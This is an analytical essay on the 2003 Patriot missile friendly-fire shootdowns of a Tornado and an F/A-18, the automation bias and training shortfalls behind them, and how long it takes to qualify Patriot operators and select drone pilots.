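After the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before the system fired. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would leave until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This changed what it meant to make a launcher ready:

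| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected what its crew thought was a missile aimed at them. As the reports came in, the operators at all three sites grew more confident that they were tracking a missile.

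Agreement of this kind is good evidence only if the operators could have made mistakes independently. Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference affected both batteries, or if operators were partly reacting to one another's reports, the extra reports were much weaker evidence than they seemed.

The tactical director, who was in charge of the air battle at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he meant the batteries to prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting held their missiles back. As soon as a launcher became ready, the computer fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

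Hawley thinks there was no ballistic missile, and that the interceptor flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker and found White's aircraft, which happened to be there. Central Command instead described a misidentification of the aircraft itself, followed by an order to launch two missiles. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley on the launcher order. Robert Riggs was a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, but he relied on unnamed Army sources for the shootdown. He also reported that none of the battalion's data recorders worked, so the investigators had nothing comparable to the tapes from the Vincennes.

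The operators could have called up the track's flight data, which would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, the missiles launched before anyone at the battery could do this. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 had also changed to a ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screens. The crew had orders to launch, but they had more time because they were further from the front. Their officers examined the flight data and held fire.

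### Where the crews' trust came from

When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for semi-automatic firing, so crews switched to automatic. The Army announced that they had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they targeted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, published soon after the 2003 shootdowns, the Army eventually reduced the number of claimed intercepts to 24, while the leader of a congressional study said the best evidence supported between zero and four.

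Hawley describes how the Army's self-congratulation over Patriot led to complacency and then to unwarranted reliance on automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports that the system had nearly engaged friendly aircraft in 1991. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers and urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, but without success. Later operational tests showed the computer misclassifying tracks. In his 2007 review, Hawley says that developers did not fully correct the problem and that information about it never reached operator training. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

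After 1991 the Army also gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. It tended to put the inexperienced ones in the battery control station and the battalion command centre, where soldiers made the decisions that mattered in 2003. Crew training concentrated on ballistic missiles. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive said that after 12 years of this, some of the skills officers needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied".

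Senior officers were still confident in Patriot on the eve of the war. Brigadier General Howard Bromberg, who commanded the Army's air and missile defence headquarters in Kuwait, told Riggs that he was "very comfortable" with its capability. A few days later, Riggs was in a command post when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. Their screens were showing a Navy F/A-18 as a missile.

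That episode makes it unlikely that every crew trusted Patriot blindly. Before the invasion, Riggs saw repeated false missile tracks in this battalion and heard its commander demand an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

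These soldiers knew that the computer could be wrong, but they had no reliable way to tell when. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked resolution. White's aircraft also produced a more convincing track than the false ones they had seen, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery.

How much an operator should have trusted a missile symbol also depended on how many friendly aircraft were flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. If the computer had mislabelled one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have been right about friendly aircraft 99.98 per cent of the time but would still have produced about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A missile symbol would then have had little better than an even chance of being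 real. The true error rate is not public, but Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, which would make the odds much worse.

### What the inquiries found

The Army board of inquiry's reports are classified, and the public knows them mainly through Hawley's quotations. The board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment" and complained of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". It thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

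In a rote drill, a missile symbol appears and the crew has to complete the right console actions in time. This is useful practice, but a crew can get a perfect score without asking whether the symbol is correct. Hawley's 2007 review adds that units tested their crews in much the same way, so good results persuaded commanders that the crews were ready for combat.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share information well enough, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The third shortfall, and the only one that directly concerned how crews worked, was that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy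 missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

The board wanted operators to have more control, and thought this would require new software and displays as well as new training. It called for "unbriefed surprises" in training, in a passage of its classified report that Hawley was able to publish. A crew that has just been briefed on false tracks will be looking for one, but in combat they have to become suspicious without a prompt.

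Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

They traced the accidents to what they called undisciplined automation, much the same fault that Bainbridge had described in industrial plants. Patriot's designers had not worked out whether operators could do the tasks left to them, or how to train them for those tasks. Crews then relied too much on the automation, as their training and commanders encouraged them to do. The team recommended changing the system so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and reconsidering how much expertise those soldiers needed.

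The inquiries largely agree, although they were not fully independent. Hawley's team used the boards' documents, the Defense Science Board heard from military investigators, and the RAF and the US Army shared evidence. But the RAF had its own reasons to scrutinise the crew that killed two of its airmen, and its inquiry also found that the Army had taught the crew to trust the system and had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

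### Operator error, design and command

The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and the Patriot crew could have addressed at most two of them.

| Contributory factor | What was wrong | Could the crew have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile classification | The computer's criteria were too broad | No |
| Rules of engagement | They allowed crews to fire on a misclassified aircraft in self-defence | No |
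| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Partly, by waiting |
| Isolated operation | Communications equipment had not arrived | No |
| Battery's identification procedures | Mode 1 codes were missing | Perhaps, by pressing for them |
| Aircraft's transponder | It had a fault that the cockpit did not show | No |
| Routes and airspace | Planners had not allowed for Patriot positions | No |
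| Instructions to aircrew | Guidance on flying without a transponder was misleading | No |

Central Command found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis about the Tornado, McCarthy (2013) warns against ending an investigation once it has found an operator to blame, because the system's design and the organisation's habits may have shaped the operator's decision. The table supports this fairly well.

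The case for operator error is stronger with the F/A-18. A later Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. Investigators who know that a track was false can pick out the data that prove it, but the director had only seconds to act, and he had been trained to trust the display, which showed a missile heading for US troops.

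Hawley's objection is persuasive against the charge that the board made. Alpha Battery's officers found the telling evidence that night, but they had more time to look. The objection would be weaker against the charge that the director did not know his batteries were in automatic mode. An officer in that post should know this before any track appears, and that judgment does not rely on hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reported that Central Command had found violations of standard launch procedures but had given no public details.

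Even so, the standby arrangement was less than two weeks old, and under it an ordinary order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Commanders had created this danger when they tried to make automatic mode safer without switching it off. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted in this case either.

### Does poor training make a weapon fully automatic?

Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Taken literally, this means the crew will fire whenever the computer would have fired by itself.

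The Tornado shootdown fits this description well. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's one check repeated part of the computer's reasoning. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the Patriot missile, so a person seems to have made the decision, but a battery that automatically fired at anything its computer classified as an anti-radiation missile would probably have done the same.

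Human decisions made more difference in the F/A-18 shootdown. Fully automatic batteries with ready launchers would have fired without any order, but here people had held the missiles back as a precaution, and a human order released them. The director was still supervising the system but misunderstood the effect of his own instruction.

Alpha Battery is harder for Hawley to explain. If Riggs's sources are right, its officers had come through the same Army training system, yet they checked the data and did not carry out an order to launch. They probably acted differently because they had time to look. The day after it shot White down, the other battery saw 15 missile symbols at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held back. Nobody could have retrained them overnight, and perhaps the shock of the day before made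 them more cautious.

The word "inadequately" is also a problem. The RAF inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, FlightGlobal called them newly trained, and Hawley would say that the Army's standard was too low. All three can be true, but if every crew that fails to stop a mistake counts as inadequately trained, no accident could be evidence against the claim.

A fair test would have to measure training separately from the result. Researchers could show each of several crews, trained in different ways, 20 tracks that the computer has classified as missiles, ten real and ten false. A crew that fires at all 20 adds nothing to the computer's classifications. Rejecting seven of the false tracks and one of the real ones would show judgement, though the missile the crew lets through might kill people.

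A 2006 operational test gives some indirect evidence. Soldiers testing new Patriot software made friendly-fire errors similar to those of 2003, and Hawley's team had already warned that the soldiers' training was falling short. But Hawley points out that when testers use badly prepared soldiers, they cannot separate the crew's failings from the system's. The evidence supports a narrower version of his claim, that crews who do not know how to question the computer will usually follow it when time is short.

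### What changed, and what Hawley still found wanting

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, first took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

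The Army's briefing on the incidents had advised units to operate the system manually. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite communications for battalion command centres and software that classified objects better. The RAF's commander called for an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's transponder failed.

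Engineers later gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, but operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so readying a launcher no longer amounts to firing it. The Army also tested a larger battalion-level coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it had begun to doubt that two people in a van should make engagement decisions.

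Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted the system could be wrong.

Hawley was much less satisfied with the changes in training. By 2017 it was not substantially longer, and most of the new material had simply been added to old courses. The Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. His team had demonstrated a more demanding way to teach, with good results, but units acquired the training equipment without adopting the method. In operational tests, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons but never clearly defined it, and Hawley complained that in practice it could mean little more than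 "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley had campaigned for these reforms for years, so it matters that others saw some of the same problems. The Armed Forces Journal article quotes J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, as saying after an operational test that Patriot required more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Gilmore's office (DOT&E) later warned that problems found in another test could persist if the Army did not correct them. The Army finished testing the next major software version in November 2017, after Hawley's paper appeared. DOT&E reported that the data supported introducing the software but classified the detailed results, so outsiders cannot tell from that test whether crews had become better at catching the computer's mistakes.

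It is unclear whether Patriots were involved in more recent friendly-fire cases. Ukraine investigated in August 2024 whether a Patriot had shot down one of its F-16s, according to a DefenseMirror headline. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a widespread suspicion that a Patriot was responsible. But people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had probably shot down the jets, which would make the incident irrelevant to Patriot crews.

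In June 2025, US and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar without American or Qatari casualties. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) credits the forces' professional and rapid response. But Patriot crews also did very well against missiles in 2003, and success against missiles is little evidence that crews would recognise a friendly aircraft that the system displays as a missile.

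## How long it takes to qualify a Patriot operator

In 2006, Hawley and colleagues estimated that the US Army needed eight or nine months to prepare someone for a Patriot console. Israel took at least 31 months to qualify the officers who made the same firing decisions. The comparison suggests that US operators had too little time to learn, although part of the gap exists because the two figures count different things.

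### From recruitment to the console

A tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant sit at a battery's two consoles. The assistant can take over some of the officer's work.

An assistant first takes the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of tests that the Army combines into scores for different kinds of work. The U.S. Army's *PATRIOT Fire Control Enhanced Operator/Maintainer (14E)*, a recruiting page archived in 2012, lists a minimum score of 104 in Mechanical Maintenance. This is not a demanding threshold, since the average is about 100. The score is a sensible way to choose people who will repair a radar, but it is much less clear that it predicts how well they will weigh conflicting evidence about an aircraft.

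Recruits do ten weeks of basic training and then about 20 weeks of Patriot training at Fort Sill in Oklahoma. In 2006 maintenance took up more than half of the Patriot course. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, describe a similar mixture a decade later, when students used the engagement screens only in the later phases. Photographs in the Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019) show students in their final exercise preparing to raise the radar and connecting power cables to the control station. A battery needs these skills, but learning them does not give students practice in deciding whether to fire. Most graduates start in other jobs in a Patriot battalion before they work at a console.

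New lieutenants have a degree but rarely have experience in air defence. Their course lasts between 18 and 19 weeks. The first six and a half cover general military subjects, and the other 12 cover both Patriot and short-range air defence, because most of the lieutenants will serve outside Patriot units. Warrant officers, who are technical specialists, can also serve as tactical control officers. The Army picks them from experienced sergeants, gives them a 35-week course and requires them to score at least 80 per cent in every exam.

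When Graves and colleagues visited units, they saw only lieutenants in the officer's seat, so the person in charge at the console often had the shortest schooling of the three groups. Sergeants normally fill the assistant's post, but the researchers saw specialists in it, who rank below sergeants, and in one unit a private.

### The gunnery tables

Most of an operator's preparation for air battles takes place in the unit, through 12 groups of tasks called gunnery tables. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes one battalion where soldiers had to pass each level of the tables within a fixed time after joining.

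| Gunnery tables | What soldiers must show | Simulated air battle | Deadline after arrival |
|---|---|---|---:|
| I to IV, basic | Individual skills and knowledge of the system | Low intensity | 90 days |
| V to VIII, intermediate | Ability to fight as part of a set crew | Medium intensity | 180 days |
| IX to XII, advanced | The same, with more advanced tactics | High intensity | 270 days |

Table VIII tests a unit's collective ability to operate and defend itself, according to *Chief Explains Air Defense Artillery Table VIII* (ShirleyJones, 2025). A master evaluator says in the U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification* that it matters most to commanders because it allows a unit to deploy. It was still in use in April 2026, when a battalion was preparing for it (DVIDS, *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA highlights the importance*, 2026).

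A Patriot unit needs at least two certified crews, but it may not have an expert to train them. Graves and colleagues found that batteries assigned the training to someone who already had another job, and often gave that person little or no preparation. One unit chose a specialist for his "knack for teaching". Some trainers had passed the ten-week Patriot Master Gunner course, which 28 per cent of students fail to complete, but others relied on their own experience and whatever materials the unit had.

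Before an overseas mission, a more expert team from the Army's air and missile defence headquarters assesses the crews for up to two weeks. In the two assessments that Graves and colleagues watched, crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, under the rules of engagement for their mission. The people running the simulator could add surprises during a battle, sometimes in response to what they heard the crew say over the radio. These battles are much closer than repeated drills to the training that investigators called for after 2003.

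Hawley and Mares warn commanders not to confuse a certified crew, which has passed its tests, with a qualified one, which can do the job. They call a crew that has just passed Table VIII a novice crew, able to handle ordinary problems but likely to struggle with ambiguous ones. Trainers had told them that soldiers arrived from school with a Table IV certificate but without the skills it was supposed to represent. Units report their number of certified crews as part of their readiness, so a commander has a reason to accept a marginal pass. Hawley and Mares wanted the tests to be independently checked and held to a fixed standard.

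### What the 2006 comparison counts

For comparison, Hawley and his colleagues chose the Israeli Patriot force and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which trains en route controllers to direct aircraft between airports.

| Operator | Time to qualify | What the figure includes |
|---|---:|---|
| US tactical control assistant | About 9 months | 19-week Patriot course and at least 4 months in a unit |
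| US tactical control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot training and at least 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Training and service as an assistant, officer training, and a year as a junior officer in a unit |
| US en route controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at the FAA Academy and 2 to 3 years of apprenticeship |

The US Army figures are estimates from people who knew the system, and they are for the quickest route to qualification. They count from the first Patriot training, so they leave out basic training.

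The Israeli figure covers service as an enlisted soldier and then as an officer. A soldier trained for four months, then spent four months to a year as a junior assistant, observing in the control station under supervision. Two more months of training qualified him as a senior assistant. The best sergeants could then become officer candidates and take seven months of officer and air defence courses. They next spent a year in a unit as junior control officers, during which they could not serve on alert crews, and finished with a two-month tactics course. At their shortest, these steps total exactly 31 months, not counting time served as a senior assistant.

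An Israeli soldier could therefore become a senior assistant in ten months, only about a month longer than an American took to qualify as one. But Israel devoted all six months of the assistant's formal training to air battles, while the American course spent less than ten weeks on them. The jobs also differed. Israeli crews on alert consisted of three officers, so an officer with at least 31 months of preparation did work that an American assistant might do after nine months.

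The difference is larger for officers and harder to dismiss. Even counting only from when Israel chose a sergeant as an officer candidate, qualification took another 21 months. An American lieutenant qualified in eight months, usually with no previous experience at a console.

The FAA gave candidates a set of aptitude tests before training. At the Academy, each student had about two instructors, usually retired controllers. One coached the student through simulated traffic while the other checked individual skills. Students then moved to a control centre and worked as apprentices until they met the required standard and their mentor judged them ready to work alone. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship, but they usually finished it faster. The FAA found that people who had spent time in a centre before the Academy learned faster and dropped out less often.

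An apprentice controller practises on real traffic every day, whereas a Patriot trainee in peacetime has no real attack to practise on. Over 28 months, the controller gains a great deal of experience that the Army would struggle to reproduce, but the Patriot trainee's lack of real practice is a reason to spend more time in simulators. The controller also spends part of the apprenticeship learning a particular stretch of airspace, which has no exact equivalent for the crew of a missile battery that moves.

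The comparison also includes no measure of results, such as whether Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. Hawley and his colleagues accepted that neither organisation necessarily had the right answer. Both comparisons are now partly out of date. Israel announced in 2024 that it was retiring its Patriots, and since that year the FAA has allowed graduates of some college programmes to skip the Academy and start at a control centre.

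### Examinations that can remove an operator

Israeli operators also had to pass hands-on examinations at intervals to stay qualified, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. Progress between grades depended on performance, so a junior assistant who learned slowly could stay in that grade for a year. The officers who directed several batteries from a battalion centre came from experienced crews and took a further six weeks of training.

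Repeated examinations make sense because operators lose their skills. A crew that passed a difficult test may not be able to pass it nine months later if it has seen no activity on its screens since. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) lists skill decay, weak operator expertise and poor coordination within crews among the main problems that earlier Patriot research had found.

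Automatic removal takes the decision away from a commander who is short of operators and might prefer to overlook a poor result. But a battery with only two crews could fail to cover its watches after one bad examination. An army that adopts the rule must either keep spare operators or accept that a battery will sometimes stand down.

The rule also depends on examinations that crews cannot learn by heart. Crews would come to recognise a repeated test, just as they do a repeated training scenario. Hawley and colleagues thought a scenario lost its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognised it and relied on their knowledge of the exercise instead of solving the problem.

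### Fixed courses and training to a standard

The US Army mostly ran courses of fixed length. Hawley and colleagues wanted soldiers to finish when they reached a required standard instead. Suppose three recruits need 14, 20 and 26 weeks to learn to recognise a doubtful track. A 20-week course would waste six weeks of the first recruit's time, and the third would join a unit unprepared.

Training to a standard would solve that problem but create others. The school would not know how many instructors and simulators it needed each month, and units would not know when to expect replacements. Some recruits would never reach the standard, so the Army would have to decide when to stop trying and what other job to give them. These are real problems, but they fall on administrators, while an unready operator endangers the unit's crews and friendly pilots.

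The gunnery tables set both a standard and a deadline. If a crew still falls short on day 180, the commander has to report being a crew short, find extra training time or lower the standard, which is the easiest of the three to hide.

Army manuals set a standard for each task, such as assigning a weapon or changing a setting, but Hawley and colleagues thought a trainee could meet every one, however strict, and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. They wanted standards based on whole scenarios of known difficulty. This was an old idea in the Patriot programme. Hawley, Howard and Martellaro (1982), in *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators*, had already developed ways to score console operators and adjust the scores for the scenario's difficulty, so that operators would not be marked down for facing a heavier attack.

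Whether long training is worthwhile also depends on how long the operator will stay in the job. Two and a half years of preparation makes little sense if the Army transfers the operator a year later, but it is worthwhile if the operator stays for ten years. Lengthening the course would probably not produce many more experts unless operators also spent more of their careers at the console. Hawley and colleagues pointed to Army aviation, where warrant officers can fly throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff jobs and command.

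### Does expertise take 5,000 hours?

To support their case, Hawley and his colleagues cited the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who wrote in 1993 that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness put the figure at 10,000. Hawley and his colleagues attributed the difference to different definitions of an expert, but went on to call Norman's estimate the "5,000 hour rule".

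Fitting 5,000 hours into two years would take 48 hours a week without a holiday, which is a problem for this argument. The research also concerns deliberate practice, in which a coach watches the learner, corrects mistakes and sets exercises to work on them, so a quiet night at a console does not count. The crews that Graves and colleagues observed before deployment spent between one and three hours a day in simulated battles. At three hours a day and 250 days a year, 5,000 hours would take nearly seven years, and an Israeli officer would have accumulated only about 1,900 hours in 31 months. The length of the Israeli and FAA programmes, both more than two years, is therefore weak support for the rule.

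Later research has also undermined the idea of a fixed number of practice hours. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) found that some players became masters after about 3,000 hours of practice, while others needed more than 23,000. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined the results of 88 studies and found that differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in performance in games and about a fifth in sports, but only around 1 per cent in professions.

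Ericsson objected that many of these studies counted practice that no coach had designed or supervised, which would make deliberate practice look less useful than it is. The objection is somewhat persuasive, particularly for the professions, where there were few studies and performance is hard to measure. But Ericsson also rejected the popular belief that 10,000 hours is a threshold, since the figure came from an average for a group of very good young violinists.

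This criticism does not justify the eight-month route. Even if practice explains little of the difference between people who already do a job, a beginner may still need it. But the criticism does mean that an army cannot simply look up the right length for a course. It has to test operators at several points and see when they stop making dangerous mistakes. Some people will take longer than others, which is another argument for training to a standard and for selecting people who learn this work quickly.

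### What Patriot soldiers thought was most dangerous

Drzymala and colleagues studied the question by interviewing soldiers. The full ranking of problems from these interviews, where 8 is the most harmful, excludes three participants who worked on communications or launchers.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
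| Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

More soldiers ranked automation bias last than gave it any other rank, though at least one ranked it first. The low ranking is surprising, because investigators had blamed excessive trust in the computer for the 2003 shootdowns. It could mean that the Army's later warnings worked. But people who accept the computer's answer without checking it are unlikely to notice that they do it, and soldiers who have heard for years that this is a serious fault may not want to admit that it is common. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that the problem had gone away.

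The method also made soldiers choose between causes and their effects. When an operator accepts a wrong identification because he doesn't know about a radar fault, the cards for automation bias and incomplete understanding both describe the same mistake. A low score for automation bias may mean only that soldiers saw it as an effect of incomplete understanding.

The high score for incomplete understanding is more persuasive because other interview answers support it. When the researchers asked which single skill would most improve supervisory control, knowledge of the system was the most common answer, with eight of 31 responses, followed by critical and adaptive thinking with seven. Soldiers said they had learned much of what they knew by studying on their own, especially on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. If so, some operators gained important knowledge only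 after the Army had declared them ready to deploy.

Drzymala and colleagues recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, and giving them a sound mental model early so they can fit later facts into it. They also wanted examiners to score supervisory skills directly, because a crew can hit the right target without understanding the situation. Only a simulator test with false tracks could show how common automation bias is.

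### Teaching judgement on a laptop

Graves and colleagues tried to teach operators more quickly what experienced operators had learned over a career. They interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the Army's air defence school and 30 in operational units, and collected events that force a crew into a difficult decision, such as whether to fight or repair a fault first. They built five modules around such events, set in a fictional war in the south-eastern United States, and called the result the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer.

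Trainees see a series of still radar pictures, each with a page of information about the enemy, the battery's equipment and the time available. They rank possible actions and choose the facts that most influenced them, and the program compares their answers with those agreed by a panel of four experienced Patriot soldiers. For each action, it squares the difference between the trainee's rank and the experts' rank, then adds up the squares. In one example, a trainee who chose the experts' three actions but swapped the first and third scored 8, which was 31 per cent of the worst possible score of 26. The program labels scores below 20 per cent "similar" to the experts, 20 to 49 per cent "related", and the rest "dissimilar".

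Sixteen enlisted Patriot operators and four warrant officers tried the trainer at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. No lieutenants took part, although the researchers had designed the trainer partly for new tactical control officers. The modules took a little over two hours on average. Mean scores were 76 per cent in the first module, 64 in the second, and 53, 42 and 48 in the three advanced ones. The scenarios got harder and the trainer gave less help as the soldiers progressed, so the lower scores don't mean that they were getting worse, but they aren't evidence of learning either.

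The evidence of learning comes from self-ratings. After the training, soldiers used a questionnaire to rate both their earlier and current skills, from 0 (no experience) to 7 (able to train others). All 11 average ratings rose, six of them by a statistically significant amount. Three of those six were for setting or revising priorities, and the others were for judging the intent of an aircraft or formation, anticipating missile launches, and anticipating that one track would split into several. The largest rise was in setting work priorities, from 3.9 to 4.9.

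Dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the problem behind both shootdowns in 2003, was not among the six. Its rating rose from 3.7 to 4.3, just short of significance. With only 18 complete sets of ratings, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Running 11 tests also raised the risk of false positives, and none of the six remains significant after a strict correction for this.

The soldiers' ratings are better evidence that they found the training useful than that it improved their decisions. People who have just spent two hours on a course tend to think they learned something, and they know what the researchers hope to hear. The study had no comparison group, and nobody tested the soldiers later in a simulator or a live exercise. Graves and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether the trainer improved decisions in real operations.

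Matching the experts is also an imperfect measure of judgement. Some soldiers disputed the panel's answers, and one said his battery used different procedures. Two became visibly frustrated, particularly over a swarm of attacking drones that the experts considered much more urgent than the soldiers did. Graves and colleagues thought an instructor could turn such disagreements into useful discussions. That seems right, and these discussions may be the trainer's greatest value, since a new operator could otherwise wait years to encounter such a case.

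### Ukrainian crews and the newer command system

Ukrainian soldiers learned to use Patriot much faster than would seem wise from the 2006 comparison. The US Army began teaching them at Fort Sill in January 2023, and about 65 completed the course in ten weeks before further training in Europe. On 4 May, a Ukrainian crew shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched Russian ballistic missile.

The soldiers Ukraine chose already had experience of air defence, many of them in combat, and American officers credited this experience for how quickly they learned. They had to learn a new machine, but they already knew how aircraft and missiles behave and what a real attack looks like. Ten weeks is therefore the time it took to convert experienced operators, who had done most of their preparation before they reached Oklahoma. Their success against missiles, like that of the US crews in 2003, does not show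 how well they could protect friendly aircraft.

Experience with Patriot may not carry over easily to the Integrated Battle Command System, which the Army approved for full-rate production in 2023. The new system connects different kinds of radar and launcher, so a crew can use a track from a distant sensor to fire a missile from another unit's launcher. Its operators have to know the weaknesses of several radars, rather than just one, and which radar produced the track on the screen.

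Cobb and colleagues began preparing for this change in 2014 by examining how the Army decides what to teach. Its usual method lists each individual's tasks but barely covers the points where crews must coordinate or make a difficult decision. They recommended adding an analysis of how teams work together and what experts do differently from novices. The air defence school agreed to try this analysis first on Patriot's air battle training. Drzymala and colleagues, also with the new system in mind, proposed teaching operators early in training how their crew fits into the wider chain of command, since another post may have information showing that a track is friendly.

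## Choosing pilots for remotely piloted aircraft

The US Air Force has better evidence for how it selects its drone pilots than the Army had for how it chose Patriot assistants, because Air Force psychologists have compared applicants' test scores with their later training results. The scores predict those results moderately well. It is much less certain that the scores identify people who will supervise an automated aircraft well or perform well in war.

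### Why the Air Force began training people who could not fly

Predator and Reaper are drones that the Air Force bought for surveillance and air strikes. A pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras, work at a ground station that may be thousands of miles from the aircraft. At first the Air Force took drone pilots from manned aircraft and from new graduates of its pilot school. *Personnel Selection Influences on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Human-System Integration* (Carretta and King, 2015) says that the Air Force gave little attention to selection because it assumed that experienced pilots could do the job after some training on the particular drone.

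This mostly worked, but demand for drones grew quickly, and moving pilots to ground stations left fewer for manned aircraft. In 2009 the Air Force created a separate career for drone pilots and a course for officers with no flying experience. The 132d Wing's *New Officer AFSC Qualification Breakdown*, an Air National Guard recruiting table from about 2013, lists the course's main stages. Trainees spent 35 days on flight screening in Pueblo, Colorado, then ten weeks learning to fly on instruments and four weeks on fundamentals at Randolph Air Force Base in Texas.

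### The tests and the medical screening

The Air Force screened applicants for the new course in almost the same way as it screened applicants to fly manned aircraft. It used aptitude tests to identify people likely to benefit from training and a medical examination to exclude people with disqualifying conditions.

Applicants first take the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test (AFOQT), a written exam. Its Pilot composite combines the sections on reading cockpit instruments, looking up figures in tables, aviation knowledge and mathematics. Applicants then take the Test of Basic Aviation Skills on a computer with a joystick and rudder pedals. In one part they have to keep a moving aeroplane on target, and in another they work out where landmarks lie relative to a drone's heading.

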